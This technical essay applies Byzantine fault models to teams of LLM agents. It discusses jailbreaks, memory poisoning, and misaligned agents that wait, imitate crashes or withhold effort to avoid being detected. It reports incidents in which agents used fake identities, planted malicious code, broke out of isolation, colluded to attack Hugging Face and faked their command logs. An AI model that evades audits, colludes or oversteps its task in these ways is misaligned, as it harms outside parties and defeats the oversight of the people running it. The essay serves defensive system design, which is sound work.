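A jailbroken agent carries out an outsider's instructions, and a deliberately misaligned agent pursues its own aims. Unlike a buggy agent, either can choose what message to send, and when, to do the most damage.

### What a jailbroken agent can send

Suppose agent A reviews a change, and the code contains a comment that an attacker wrote to take A over. To decide what A might now send to B, C and D, a designer can reason as follows:

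1. A model's output depends on the text in its context, and the attacker has written part of that text.
2. The model can produce any message the protocol allows. It must be able to write both "deploy" and "hold", and a free-text report can contain anything.
3. The attacker may know the protocol and ask for the most harmful combination, such as "deploy" to B and "hold" to D.
4. The attacker may not gain full control, but the designer can't list in advance the messages that an attacker will fail to obtain.

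A's messages can therefore contain arbitrary content, and without further protection A counts as Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) assumes that malicious agents in an LLM team are Byzantine. They may insert advertisements into answers, give one another full marks, stay silent, send different answers to different agents, or collude.

A jailbreak changes what the model writes, but not what the ordinary software around it does with the text. That software can restrict A to a milder class of fault:

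| Restriction | What A can still do | Resulting class |
|---|---|---|
| None | lie, equivocate, alter the votes it relays | Byzantine |
| All agents sign their messages, and A has no key but its own | lie, equivocate, withhold messages | authenticated Byzantine |
| Ordinary code holds A's key and signs only one vote per change | lie, send its vote late or only to some agents | value, timing or omission |
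| All messages go on one board that shows everyone the same text | lie, post late or not at all | value, timing or omission |
| A's only tool forwards test results that the test program has signed | withhold or delay a result | timing or omission |

With a shared board and a fixed deadline, B, C and D all count the same votes, so they agree no matter how many agents an attacker has jailbroken. For the decision to reflect honest tests, a majority of the agents must still be correct (n ≥ 2f + 1).

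Each restriction means trusting another component instead. If the board's software shows B and C different pages, equivocation is possible again. Jo's design doesn't need a trusted board, because agents distribute their answers through a reliable broadcast protocol that handles conflicting versions. That protocol requires extra messages, and Jo assumes a synchronous network.

### A faulty set that changes

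Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a different one of four agents each week, and the operator clears that agent's context the same day. After four weeks, all four count as faulty under the classical definition, although only one was ever jailbroken at a time. As with occasional wrong answers, a limit of f = 1 makes sense here only if it applies separately to each short period.

Whether clearing the context is enough depends on where the attacker's text is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they last. Clearing the context ends attacks that affect a single call to the model or a whole session. Other attacks write to the agent's long-term memory, so a document A found in a web search can influence an unrelated session weeks later. Chu cites one such attack, MINJA, which planted false memories through ordinary queries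 with a 98.2% success rate. Others are in the model's weights, and the operator can remove them only by repairing or replacing the model. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that outlast a session.

A jailbroken agent can also pass the instruction on to other agents. Chu describes how one compromised agent can take over a whole network because its peers trust its messages. Suppose a group of four starts with one jailbroken agent, and each jailbroken agent converts one other per round. Two agents are jailbroken after the first round, which exceeds the limit of f = 1, and all four are after the second.

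A shared board doesn't prevent this and may speed it up, since every agent reads what A posts. A fixed vocabulary helps because a message that can only be "deploy" or "hold" can't carry an instruction. The board limits how a faulty agent can affect a vote, while the fixed vocabulary helps keep the number of faulty agents within f.

If the attacker's text is still on the board when the operator clears A's context, A will read it again and may be jailbroken again. Clearing the context also erases A's memory of its own votes, so A may vote again and contradict itself, like a process that restarts without stable storage. Ordinary code should therefore keep a list of A's votes and return only that list to A, because restoring the whole conversation would also restore the attack.

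### An agent that waits

A deliberately misaligned agent may follow the protocol as long as doing so serves its aims. Suppose A wants the group to deploy a particular change containing a flaw that A can use later. A reviews the first 999 changes honestly. Up to that point, B, C and D have received exactly the messages a correct agent would have sent, so they cannot tell from those messages that A is misaligned.

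When A does deviate, it can choose a deviation that looks like an ordinary fault:

- **Silence:** A stops responding just before a close vote, as if it had crashed.
- **Delay:** A's objection arrives after the deadline, as if the company that runs the model were overloaded.
- **An apparently honest mistake:** A overlooks one flaw in a long review, as a buggy agent might.

The Byzantine class contains all the narrower fault classes, so an agent that has only ever crashed may be one that can only crash, or it may be a Byzantine agent that has not yet done anything else.

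No number of uneventful reviews can therefore establish a narrow fault model, such as one in which A cannot equivocate, although two conflicting votes with A's signature would refute it. The earlier estimate that about 5,250 crashes in a row would be enough evidence in Powell's example was based on treating each failure as a random draw from the same distribution. That may be reasonable for hardware, but an agent that chooses when to deviate could crash 5,250 times and then send a false vote.

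Imitating a weaker fault also limits what the agent can do. As long as A only withholds messages, a protocol that tolerates omission faults still works, as it does against a jammer. But A may switch to something worse, or more than f agents may act together. A designer who wants to rely on a narrower fault model therefore needs to prevent A from acting outside it, for example with the restrictions in the table above. These work whatever A's aims are, provided A can't get around them.

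### The 122 test runs

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of agents that acted covertly without being told to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were solving a cyber security challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two such networks. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test.

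The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. No agent broke out of the test environment.

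Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

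These actions violate several assumptions of the usual fault models. The Byzantine model assumes that a recipient knows who sent each message, but this agent could appear as several people. If a group gave each account one vote, a single faulty agent could cast several. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A designer therefore could not use nine runs out of 43 as a rate in a reliability calculation.

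The incident doesn't establish that any of the models had lasting aims of its own. AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. It also concluded that the faulty prompts only partly explain the agent's behaviour, since it sometimes did the same when it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied that question in simulated replications. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A model's belief that its targets are simulated is therefore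 a poor safeguard, because the model may reach the same conclusion about real people.

Motive matters for estimating how often such behaviour will occur outside tests, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate that.

### Deviations that leave proof

AISI noticed the incident because of unusual network traffic. In a system where agents only exchange messages, a deviation may leave evidence in the messages themselves. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006), in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, proposed finding Byzantine processes in this way instead of masking their faults. They distinguish two kinds of behaviour that others can detect:

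- A process is *detectably faulty* if its messages could not have come from a correct process. An example is a server that confirms it has stored a file and later denies having it.
- A process is *detectably ignorant* if it acts as though it never received a message from a correct process.

In their design, each process logs everything it receives and sends, and regularly signs a short code computed from the whole log. An auditor first checks that the log matches all the codes the process has signed. If it doesn't, the process has kept two versions of its history. The auditor then runs a fresh copy of the process's program on the logged inputs and checks that it produces the logged outputs. If either check fails, the auditor has signed evidence that any other process can verify. Haeberlen and colleagues later wrote that in the full system, PeerReview, a correct process can always defend itself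 against a false accusation.

Like Schneider's fail-stop processor, this design needs only f + 1 processes to detect faults. But Haeberlen and colleagues concede that detection is not enough for faults with serious and irreversible effects. The risk of being caught can discourage cheating, but it may not deter a misaligned agent that needs to deviate successfully only once.

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov determine which faults messages can reveal. In one example, two processes each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and reports the total. If the reported total is 23, at least one process is faulty, because the highest possible total is 20. If the true total is 12 and the third process reports 17, the recipient has no reason to suspect a fault.

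They divide all faults into four classes:

- **Commission:** the messages that correct processes have seen are enough to show that one of the suspects is faulty.
- **Omission:** the proof would also require knowing that some message was not sent or not received.
- **Ambiguous:** somebody must be faulty, but it may not be any of the suspects. A total of 23 doesn't prove that the process that did the addition is at fault, because it may have received a 13.
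- **Non-observable:** everything the correct processes have seen could have happened with no faulty process at all.

Of the four fault classes, only commission and omission faults are detectable. For the other two, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct a second run in which the suspects are correct but the observers see exactly the same messages. Observers who accused the faulty suspects in the first run would therefore also accuse them in the second, wrongly.

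Without a bound on message delay, omission faults are harder to detect than commission faults because the missing message may still arrive. If A ignores a request, B can suspect it but has to withdraw the suspicion when A answers. A could exploit this by always answering late. In an asynchronous group of four with f = 1, detecting commission faults takes three messages for every message in the original protocol in the worst case, while detecting omission faults takes seven.

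### Bad advice and withheld effort

Bad advice in a valid form is usually non-observable. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's model, each process has a private terminal whose inputs no other process can see, and the results of A's own tests are such inputs. If A's tests fail and it votes "deploy", it sends the same message a correct agent would send if its tests had passed.

The designer can make some of these lies provable by changing what the protocol requires:

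| What A does | Under a loose protocol | Under a stricter protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Votes "deploy" after a failed test | non-observable | commission, if the test program sends its signed result to everyone and the vote must match it |
| Runs three tests and claims ten | non-observable | omission, if A must supply a signed result for each of the ten |
| Reads the code carelessly and reports no problems | non-observable | still non-observable |
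| Recommends a poor design with plausible reasons | non-observable | still non-observable |

The last two rows remain unprovable because they concern judgement. The protocol can require a review of a certain length or an answer to every checklist question, but A can supply these without making its best effort. If other agents later find a flaw that A missed, that shows the review was inadequate, but not whether A could have done better. If A withholds effort on purpose, its messages can be identical to those of a less capable agent.

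Replaying the log does not solve this problem for an LLM agent. Haeberlen and colleagues assume a deterministic program, but a model that samples its answers may give a different one during the audit even if the agent is correct. Recording the random choices might make the run reproducible, but the audit would only confirm that A ran the prescribed model on the logged text. If the misaligned aims are in the model, the fresh copy has them too and gives the same bad advice, so A passes. A jailbroken agent would also pass, because the attacker's text is among the logged inputs and the copy responds to it in the same way.

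The log would at least contain the attacker's text, where a person could find it. But an automatic audit needs a standard of correct behaviour that doesn't come from the model. A test result can sometimes provide one.

A misaligned agent that wants to avoid exposure will therefore prefer to give bad advice or withhold effort rather than equivocate. The other agents can then protect themselves only by judging the content of its messages.

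### Faulty and adversarial agents

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol in which agents do this. The paper divides Byzantine agents into two groups. A *faulty* agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of limited ability or internal errors. An *adversarial* agent departs from the protocol, for instance by giving wrong answers on purpose or sending different answers to different neighbours. According to the paper, other agents cannot tell the two apart.

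In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers the question alone. In each round, it sends its answer to its neighbours, then solves the problem independently before scoring the answers it receives on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the assumed limit on Byzantine neighbours. It then revises its own answer using the rest. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if every agent answers once.

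Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. Most tests had four strong agents, two weak ones that counted as faulty, and one adversarial agent. The HMMT-25 test had four strong agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial agents. The adversarial agents repeated a weak model's answers to unrelated questions and claimed complete confidence in them. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, including the adversarial ones, before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

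| Questions | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH test set | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

Letting a faulty agent rate its own reliability is dangerous. In the AIME test, one agent that always claimed full confidence left every agent with a wrong answer to every question. SAC prevented this collapse, but the exchange didn't always help the strong agents. In the AIME test, their average accuracy fell from 74% on their first answers to 67% after the exchange, and in the HMMT test it fell from 100% to 93%.

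The adversary was also easy to filter out, because it answered an unrelated question, and an agent that has solved the problem itself is likely to reject such an answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this attack, on groups of seven or nine agents. A misaligned agent would more likely offer a plausible wrong solution. It could also put an instruction to the scoring model in its answer, since its neighbours have to read the answer before they can discard it.

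The mathematical guarantee is limited too. Lee and colleagues claim that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but their filter ensures this only for reliable agents, not for faulty ones. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer 0.3, an adversary's answer 0.4 and every reliable agent's answer 0.9. It discards only answers that score lower than its own, so it keeps the adversary's. Even for reliable agents, the guarantee covers only scores, which can be wrong.

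If peers can't distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones, the protocol can't treat them differently. SAC applies the same filter to both, and F covers both. In a further test with 30 mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues kept the number of Byzantine agents at three but replaced weak agents with adversarial ones. In the fully connected network, the majority of all seven agents was right on 25 problems with one adversary, 26 with two and 28 with three. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The adversaries were also only repeating a weak model's answers.

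The split still helps in deciding what the protocol should achieve. An honest agent that gives a wrong answer may correct it after seeing better ones, which is why Lee and colleagues call faulty agents *temporary* Byzantine agents. On MATH-500, the weak agents in the fully connected network improved from 42% to 55%. A protocol that permanently excluded every agent after a wrong answer would lose this benefit. But because SAC never expels anyone, a misaligned agent can exploit this tolerance by posing as a weak agent.

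The split could also support a hybrid fault model with a separate limit for each group, although Lee and colleagues use only one limit. Tests can help the designer estimate how many honest agents will be wrong about the same question, but they can't establish the limit on adversarial agents, which may behave well whenever someone is testing them. To set that limit, the designer has to consider how many agents run the same model and how many an attacker could reach with the same text.

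## Is it too pessimistic or too optimistic to treat every learned agent as Byzantine?

Agents often can't tell whether another agent is weak, jailbroken or misaligned, so a cautious designer might treat every AI agent as possibly Byzantine. In practice, this means assuming that up to f of the n agents may do anything and that the rest follow the protocol exactly. This assumption can be both too pessimistic about the faulty agents, which may behave much better than assumed, and too optimistic about the others, which may behave much worse.

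### Most faults are not attacks

Treating every learned agent as Byzantine may be too pessimistic because it means designing for equivocation and collusion, which seem to be rare. None of the 14 failure modes that Cemri and Pan found in LLM teams requires a malicious agent, and nearly all the failures can be read as wrong, badly timed or missing messages. But those teams were doing ordinary tasks, and the proportions would change once somebody attacked one. Assuming that equivocation and collusion are rare is reasonable for an agent that reads only its own company's files, but much less so for one that reads web pages and e-mails from strangers.

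Preparing for the worst case is also expensive because it requires more agents, each of which runs a large model on every task. A group needs seven agents to tolerate two Byzantine ones, whereas five or even three may be enough if the faults are milder.

The number of messages matters less than the classical literature suggests, because ordinary software can send even a thousand short votes using almost no compute. Compute use grows when models have to read and judge one another's answers, as in Self-Anchored Consensus.

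The last premise is that real faulty agents do far less damage than the worst possible adversary. If so, a group may tolerate many more of them than Byzantine fault bounds allow.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report results that seem to support this. They connected seven agents in several kinds of network and made between one and six of them "malicious". The normal agents ran GPT-4o-mini, and the malicious ones ran the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Each group answered ten school mathematics problems and ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The agents first answered alone, then saw their neighbours' answers and could revise their own.

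These are the results with six malicious agents. The percentages cover the answers of all seven agents, before and after the exchange.

| Network | Mathematics: agents right | Mathematics: group right | Safety: agents right | Safety: group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 63% → 81% | 9 of 10 | 27% → 74% | 8 of 10 |
| Star with the normal agent at the centre | 64% → 87% | 9 of 10 | 34% → 94% | 9 of 10 |
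| Star with a malicious agent at the centre | 71% → 74% | 8 of 10 | 23% → 34% | 1 of 10 |
| Chain | 63% → 69% | 7 of 10 | 23% → 46% | 2 of 10 |

Zheng and colleagues compare this with the classical bound, which allows only two Byzantine agents among seven, and conclude that LLM agents often exceed it.

The bound still holds because it describes the worst case. If three of seven agents are Byzantine and messages are unsigned, no protocol can succeed against everything those three might do. Three particular faulty agents may still be too weak to cause a failure.

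The attackers in this experiment were very weak. The only prompts that Zheng and colleagues list are instructions to be helpful and, for mathematics, to solve the problem step by step. In the fully connected mathematics test, the seven agents gave 70 first answers, of which 44 were right. The one normal agent gave only ten of the 70, so the six malicious agents gave at least 34 right answers out of 60. After the exchange, 57 answers were right, at least 47 of them from malicious agents. These agents made honest mistakes and often corrected them when they saw a better answer, which a saboteur would not have done.

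The task was also one an agent can check. An agent that can solve a problem by itself doesn't need to trust the others, and if every correct agent can solve it, they all reach the same right answer without exchanging messages. The bound applies when correct agents depend on others for information. For instance, only A knows how A's tests came out, so B cannot work out A's vote alone.

The classical agreement condition applies only to correct agents. With six Byzantine agents out of seven, it holds trivially because only one agent is correct. Agreement is much harder to achieve with three Byzantine agents and four correct ones, because the Byzantine agents can tell different things to different correct agents. The listed prompts did not include instructions for the malicious agents to do this.

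Even the comparison group of "traditional" agents, which had fixed answers, went beyond the bound. In the fully connected network, it still produced the right result with three malicious agents out of seven, because the four right answers formed a majority.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed CP-WBFT, the method whose reliance on reported confidence failed in Lee and colleagues' later tests. Another version uses a classifier to estimate each agent's confidence from its model's internal states. With six malicious agents out of seven, all fully connected, every agent ended with the right answer to every question. This required the six malicious agents to follow the rule that an agent adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.

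The experiment does show that a capable agent can correct several weaker ones on questions it can solve. This is useful evidence about buggy agents, but it is almost no evidence about jailbroken or misaligned ones, which are the usual reason for choosing a Byzantine model.

### Honest agents that fail to agree

The opposite objection is that the model is too optimistic about the n − f agents it treats as correct. These agents must follow the protocol exactly, their number must not fall during the run, and no message may make one of them faulty. Conventional software can nearly meet these requirements. It is less certain that a prompted LLM can, and it may have difficulty even in a group with no attacker.

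In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents about the simplest consensus task possible. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

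Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Ordinary code could solve this task every time by having each agent send its number to everyone and then adopt the smallest it has seen, so that all agree after one exchange.

Groups with no Byzantine agents also did worse when the prompt warned that some might be present. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% with the warning and 75.4% without it, and the groups took twice as long to converge when warned. This supports the objection that treating every agent as Byzantine is too pessimistic.

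Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. These attackers could not equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages, so they were much weaker than the Byzantine model allows. With one, two or three attackers, the group was large enough to meet the classical bound, yet even one made the success rate collapse.

Nearly all the failures were time-outs. The attackers often kept the group from finishing but rarely got it to settle on an invalid result. The stopping rule probably contributed, because it requires two thirds of the whole group to vote to stop. With three or four attackers, that means eight votes, so if the attackers vote to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop, and one hesitant honest agent keeps the run going. For a group deciding whether to deploy a change, a stall is much less harmful than a split decision,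 but one bad agent can still block every decision.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The agents saw only the previous round's numbers, and a run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number. With 15 honest agents, the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 permits up to seven Byzantine ones, but the groups often failed well below that limit. With six Byzantine agents, none of 30 runs succeeded, whether they lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

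A standard technique from classical research repaired most of the damage. Before an honest agent sees the numbers from a round, a filter sorts them and removes the f smallest and the f largest. Suppose seven agents, two of them Byzantine, send

1, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 49

With f = 2, the filter removes 1, 18, 24 and 49, leaving 20, 21 and 22. A Byzantine number can survive only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. The filter has removed at least f numbers below it and f above it, and at most f − 1 other agents are Byzantine, so at least one number on each side must be honest.

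The next table shows how often the groups succeeded at different settings of "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

| Temperature | No Byzantine agents | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
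| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. Anand and Pappas set the filter for six attackers and tested it with none, two and four. Every run with the filter succeeded, while without it 60% succeeded with no attackers, 30% with two and 20% with four. The filter helped little in a different network where agents heard only from some of the others, because the groups already did well without it.

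The filter kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas attribute this, like the results with six malicious agents out of seven, to weak attackers. The attackers were prompted to push the numbers towards one end of the range, but the filter removes such extreme values, and they were not told about it. An attacker that chose numbers within the honest range could get past the filter.

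These results don't refute the classical theorem either, since it guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that a group of well-meaning agents will invent one. The honest agents had a goal and some advice but no exact protocol, so they hardly count as correct processes in the classical sense. All three models are also small, and larger ones would probably do better.

In practice, ordinary code should run the protocol, as the filter partly does. If code sends, relays and counts the votes, a model can't break the protocol by losing track of it. But models still supply the votes, and the hardest assumption to defend is that only a limited number of those votes will be wrong.

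### Seven agents, one cause

Suppose a group has seven agents and tolerates two Byzantine ones. Each agent fails with probability 0.05 during a task. If they fail independently, the probability that exactly k of them fail is

C(7, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from seven. For k = 0, 1 and 2 this gives about 0.6983, 0.2573 and 0.0406. The group therefore exceeds its limit, with three or more failures, with probability

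1 − 0.6983 − 0.2573 − 0.0406 ≈ 0.0038

Now suppose one cause disables all seven agents together, such as a document that jailbreaks the model they all run. The group then fails with probability 0.05, the same as a single agent and about 13 times the probability under independence.

Most real groups probably lie between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that a cause common to all the agents occurs with probability 0.005, a tenth of each agent's risk.

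| Source of failures | Seven agents, f = 2 | Thirteen agents, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0038 | 0.0003 |
| One tenth from a common cause | 0.0078 | 0.0052 |
| All from a common cause | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding six agents cuts the group's risk of failure by a factor of 13 if the agents fail independently. If a tenth of the risk is common to all the agents, adding six cuts the group's risk by only a third, and adding more can't bring it below 0.005. As with hardware, a test that measures only how often one agent fails can't distinguish between these rows.

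### Different models, same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to run the agents on different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models to see how different they really are. They checked whether pairs of models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had chosen the same wrong answer.

On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random wrong answers.

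Suppose two of three agents answer a question wrongly. If they give the same wrong answer, they outvote the agent that is right. At the average rate on the first leaderboard, this would happen in 60% of such cases instead of 33%. Otherwise, no answer has a majority, which at least shows that something is wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because two models that give the same correct answer would then both be marked wrong. But if the pattern is real, a designer who picks the best model from each company may get less protection against shared mistakes than one who picks worse models.

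Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A designer who lists which agents may fail together would have put these two in separate sets.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. They don't measure how much more likely one model is to err when another does, which matters more for a vote with only two options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation.

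Human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that the paper cites, but those people were not answering the same questions. Some correlation is also inevitable, because an unpredictable event surprises every forecaster at once. The figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't transfer directly to a formula for votes on software. Still, it suggests that the correlation of 0.08 that Patel and colleagues assumed for models from different families is much too low.

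### The Hugging Face incident

Wrong answers can coincide even when agents have no contact with one another, but agents in a July 2026 OpenAI test deviated together because they were talking to one another.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but some broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

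The agents all installed software from the same internal store. One of them, whose task was impossible, noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. Others replied in the same way, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board.

Many of them also had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. They had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. On 11 July one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. Hundreds of others then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

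A group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members, or 599 wrong ones if a trusted program counts the votes. Seven hundred wrong members would exceed both limits.

The speed of the change is a bigger problem for a fixed f. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then quickly rose to more than 90%. Anyone who had measured the share just before this rise and set f at a third of the group would have been wrong within hours. The number of deviating agents depended on what they had just read, so it was not a stable property of the model.

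The incident also bears on the assumption that messages can't corrupt a correct agent. Most of the agents on the board weren't correct to begin with, since they were already trying to cheat on their tests. But attacking an outside company went further, and they did it after reading messages from other agents. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. No one had to trick or jailbreak them. METR says they may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

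About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so the 700 decisions to join look more like a few observations repeated many times than 700 separate ones.

It is also unclear which group the 700 should be compared with. They were 58% of the agents that ever used the board. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, 700 is at most a few per cent. The agents on the board were self-selected, since most had found it while looking for ways to cheat. Those that never found it weren't invited to join the attack, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

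One incident can refute the claim that deviating agents always stay below a third of a group, but it isn't enough to estimate a better number. The main model was not intended for release, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity by the other model. The agents were not running a consensus protocol, so none failed. METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and METR warns that those agents made mistakes it may not have caught.

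This case also supports critics who find the Byzantine model too pessimistic. The model allows faulty agents to collude perfectly and to know everything relevant. These agents did collude on a large scale. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But they sometimes came into conflict, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set the scorer to read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings they had already calculated. The Byzantine model assumes more knowledge than these agents had, although a limit of one third on faulty agents would have been far too low for the number that joined in.

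### Agreeing on a bad plan

The agents on the message board did not lack agreement. A good consensus protocol would have helped them decide which server to attack next.

Agreement and correctness are separate goals, and the experiments above measure different ones. Zheng and colleagues counted right answers, while Berdoz and colleagues, like Anand and Pappas, measured agreement on a number whose value didn't matter. A group could agree every time in the number game and still approve flawed changes when all its members overlook the flaw.

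Protecting agreement can even make the decision worse. Suppose seven honest agents estimate how many of a program's 50 functions a change will break. Six of them miss a serious flaw and the seventh finds it, so their estimates are

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 30

A filter with f = 2 removes 0, 0, 2 and 30, and the group settles on 1. The filter discards the number from the only agent that found the flaw, just as it would discard an attacker's, because both are extreme. This did no harm in the number game, where any honest number was as good as another. If one agent may know something the others don't, the designer should also pass extreme values to someone who can check the reasons for them.

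Asking another model to check is less helpful than it sounds. Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Running the changed program can reveal an error that all the models share, provided the test doesn't depend on the same mistaken idea.

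### Restrictions and separate limits

A hybrid model lies between trusting the agents and treating them all as Byzantine. Ordinary software prevents some kinds of fault, and the designer sets separate limits for the rest. This answers much of the objection that the Byzantine model is too pessimistic. Suppose the seven agents vote on a trusted shared board, which prevents equivocation. On a question with one right answer, the group tolerates three wrong votes instead of two. If failures are independent, the probability of exceeding the limit falls from 0.0038 to about 0.0002.

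This helps only if the board is reliable. If every failure of the board counts as a failure of the group, the advantage disappears once the board fails in more than about one decision in 280. A simple, well-tested program should fail much less often than that under normal conditions.

A safeguard may not hold when agents look for a way around it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but the package store they shared was not designed to keep its users apart, and agents could defeat the isolation with a permission as harmless as creating a folder. Agents also learned to fake the record of the commands they ran. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts, although all those it noticed were small tests. An audit that relied on these records would have checked commands that the agents had never run.

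A gap in a barrier can also cause several agents to fail together, since the agent that finds it can tell the others. The failure rate during normal use is therefore a poor guide to how well a barrier will hold. A designer has more reason to trust a restriction if the component that enforces it does nothing else and the agents can only submit votes to it.

Hybrid limits can also account for shared models by counting models as well as agents. Suppose the seven agents run on four models, with two agents on each of three models and one on the fourth, and a fault in any one model may make all its agents Byzantine. The condition for adversary structures requires that no three of the sets of agents that may fail together cover the whole group. Any three of these models leave out at least one agent, so the group can tolerate the loss of a whole model. If the same seven agents ran on only three models,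 it could not, because those three models would cover every agent.

This calculation assumes that only one model fails at a time, which is doubtful given the evidence on shared errors. It is still a better starting point than assuming that at most two of seven agents will fail, because the designer has to identify what could affect several agents at once. If one document could affect all of them, no way of counting their votes will protect the group. In that case, an action that would be hard to undo should wait until a person approves it or it passes a test the agents can't alter.
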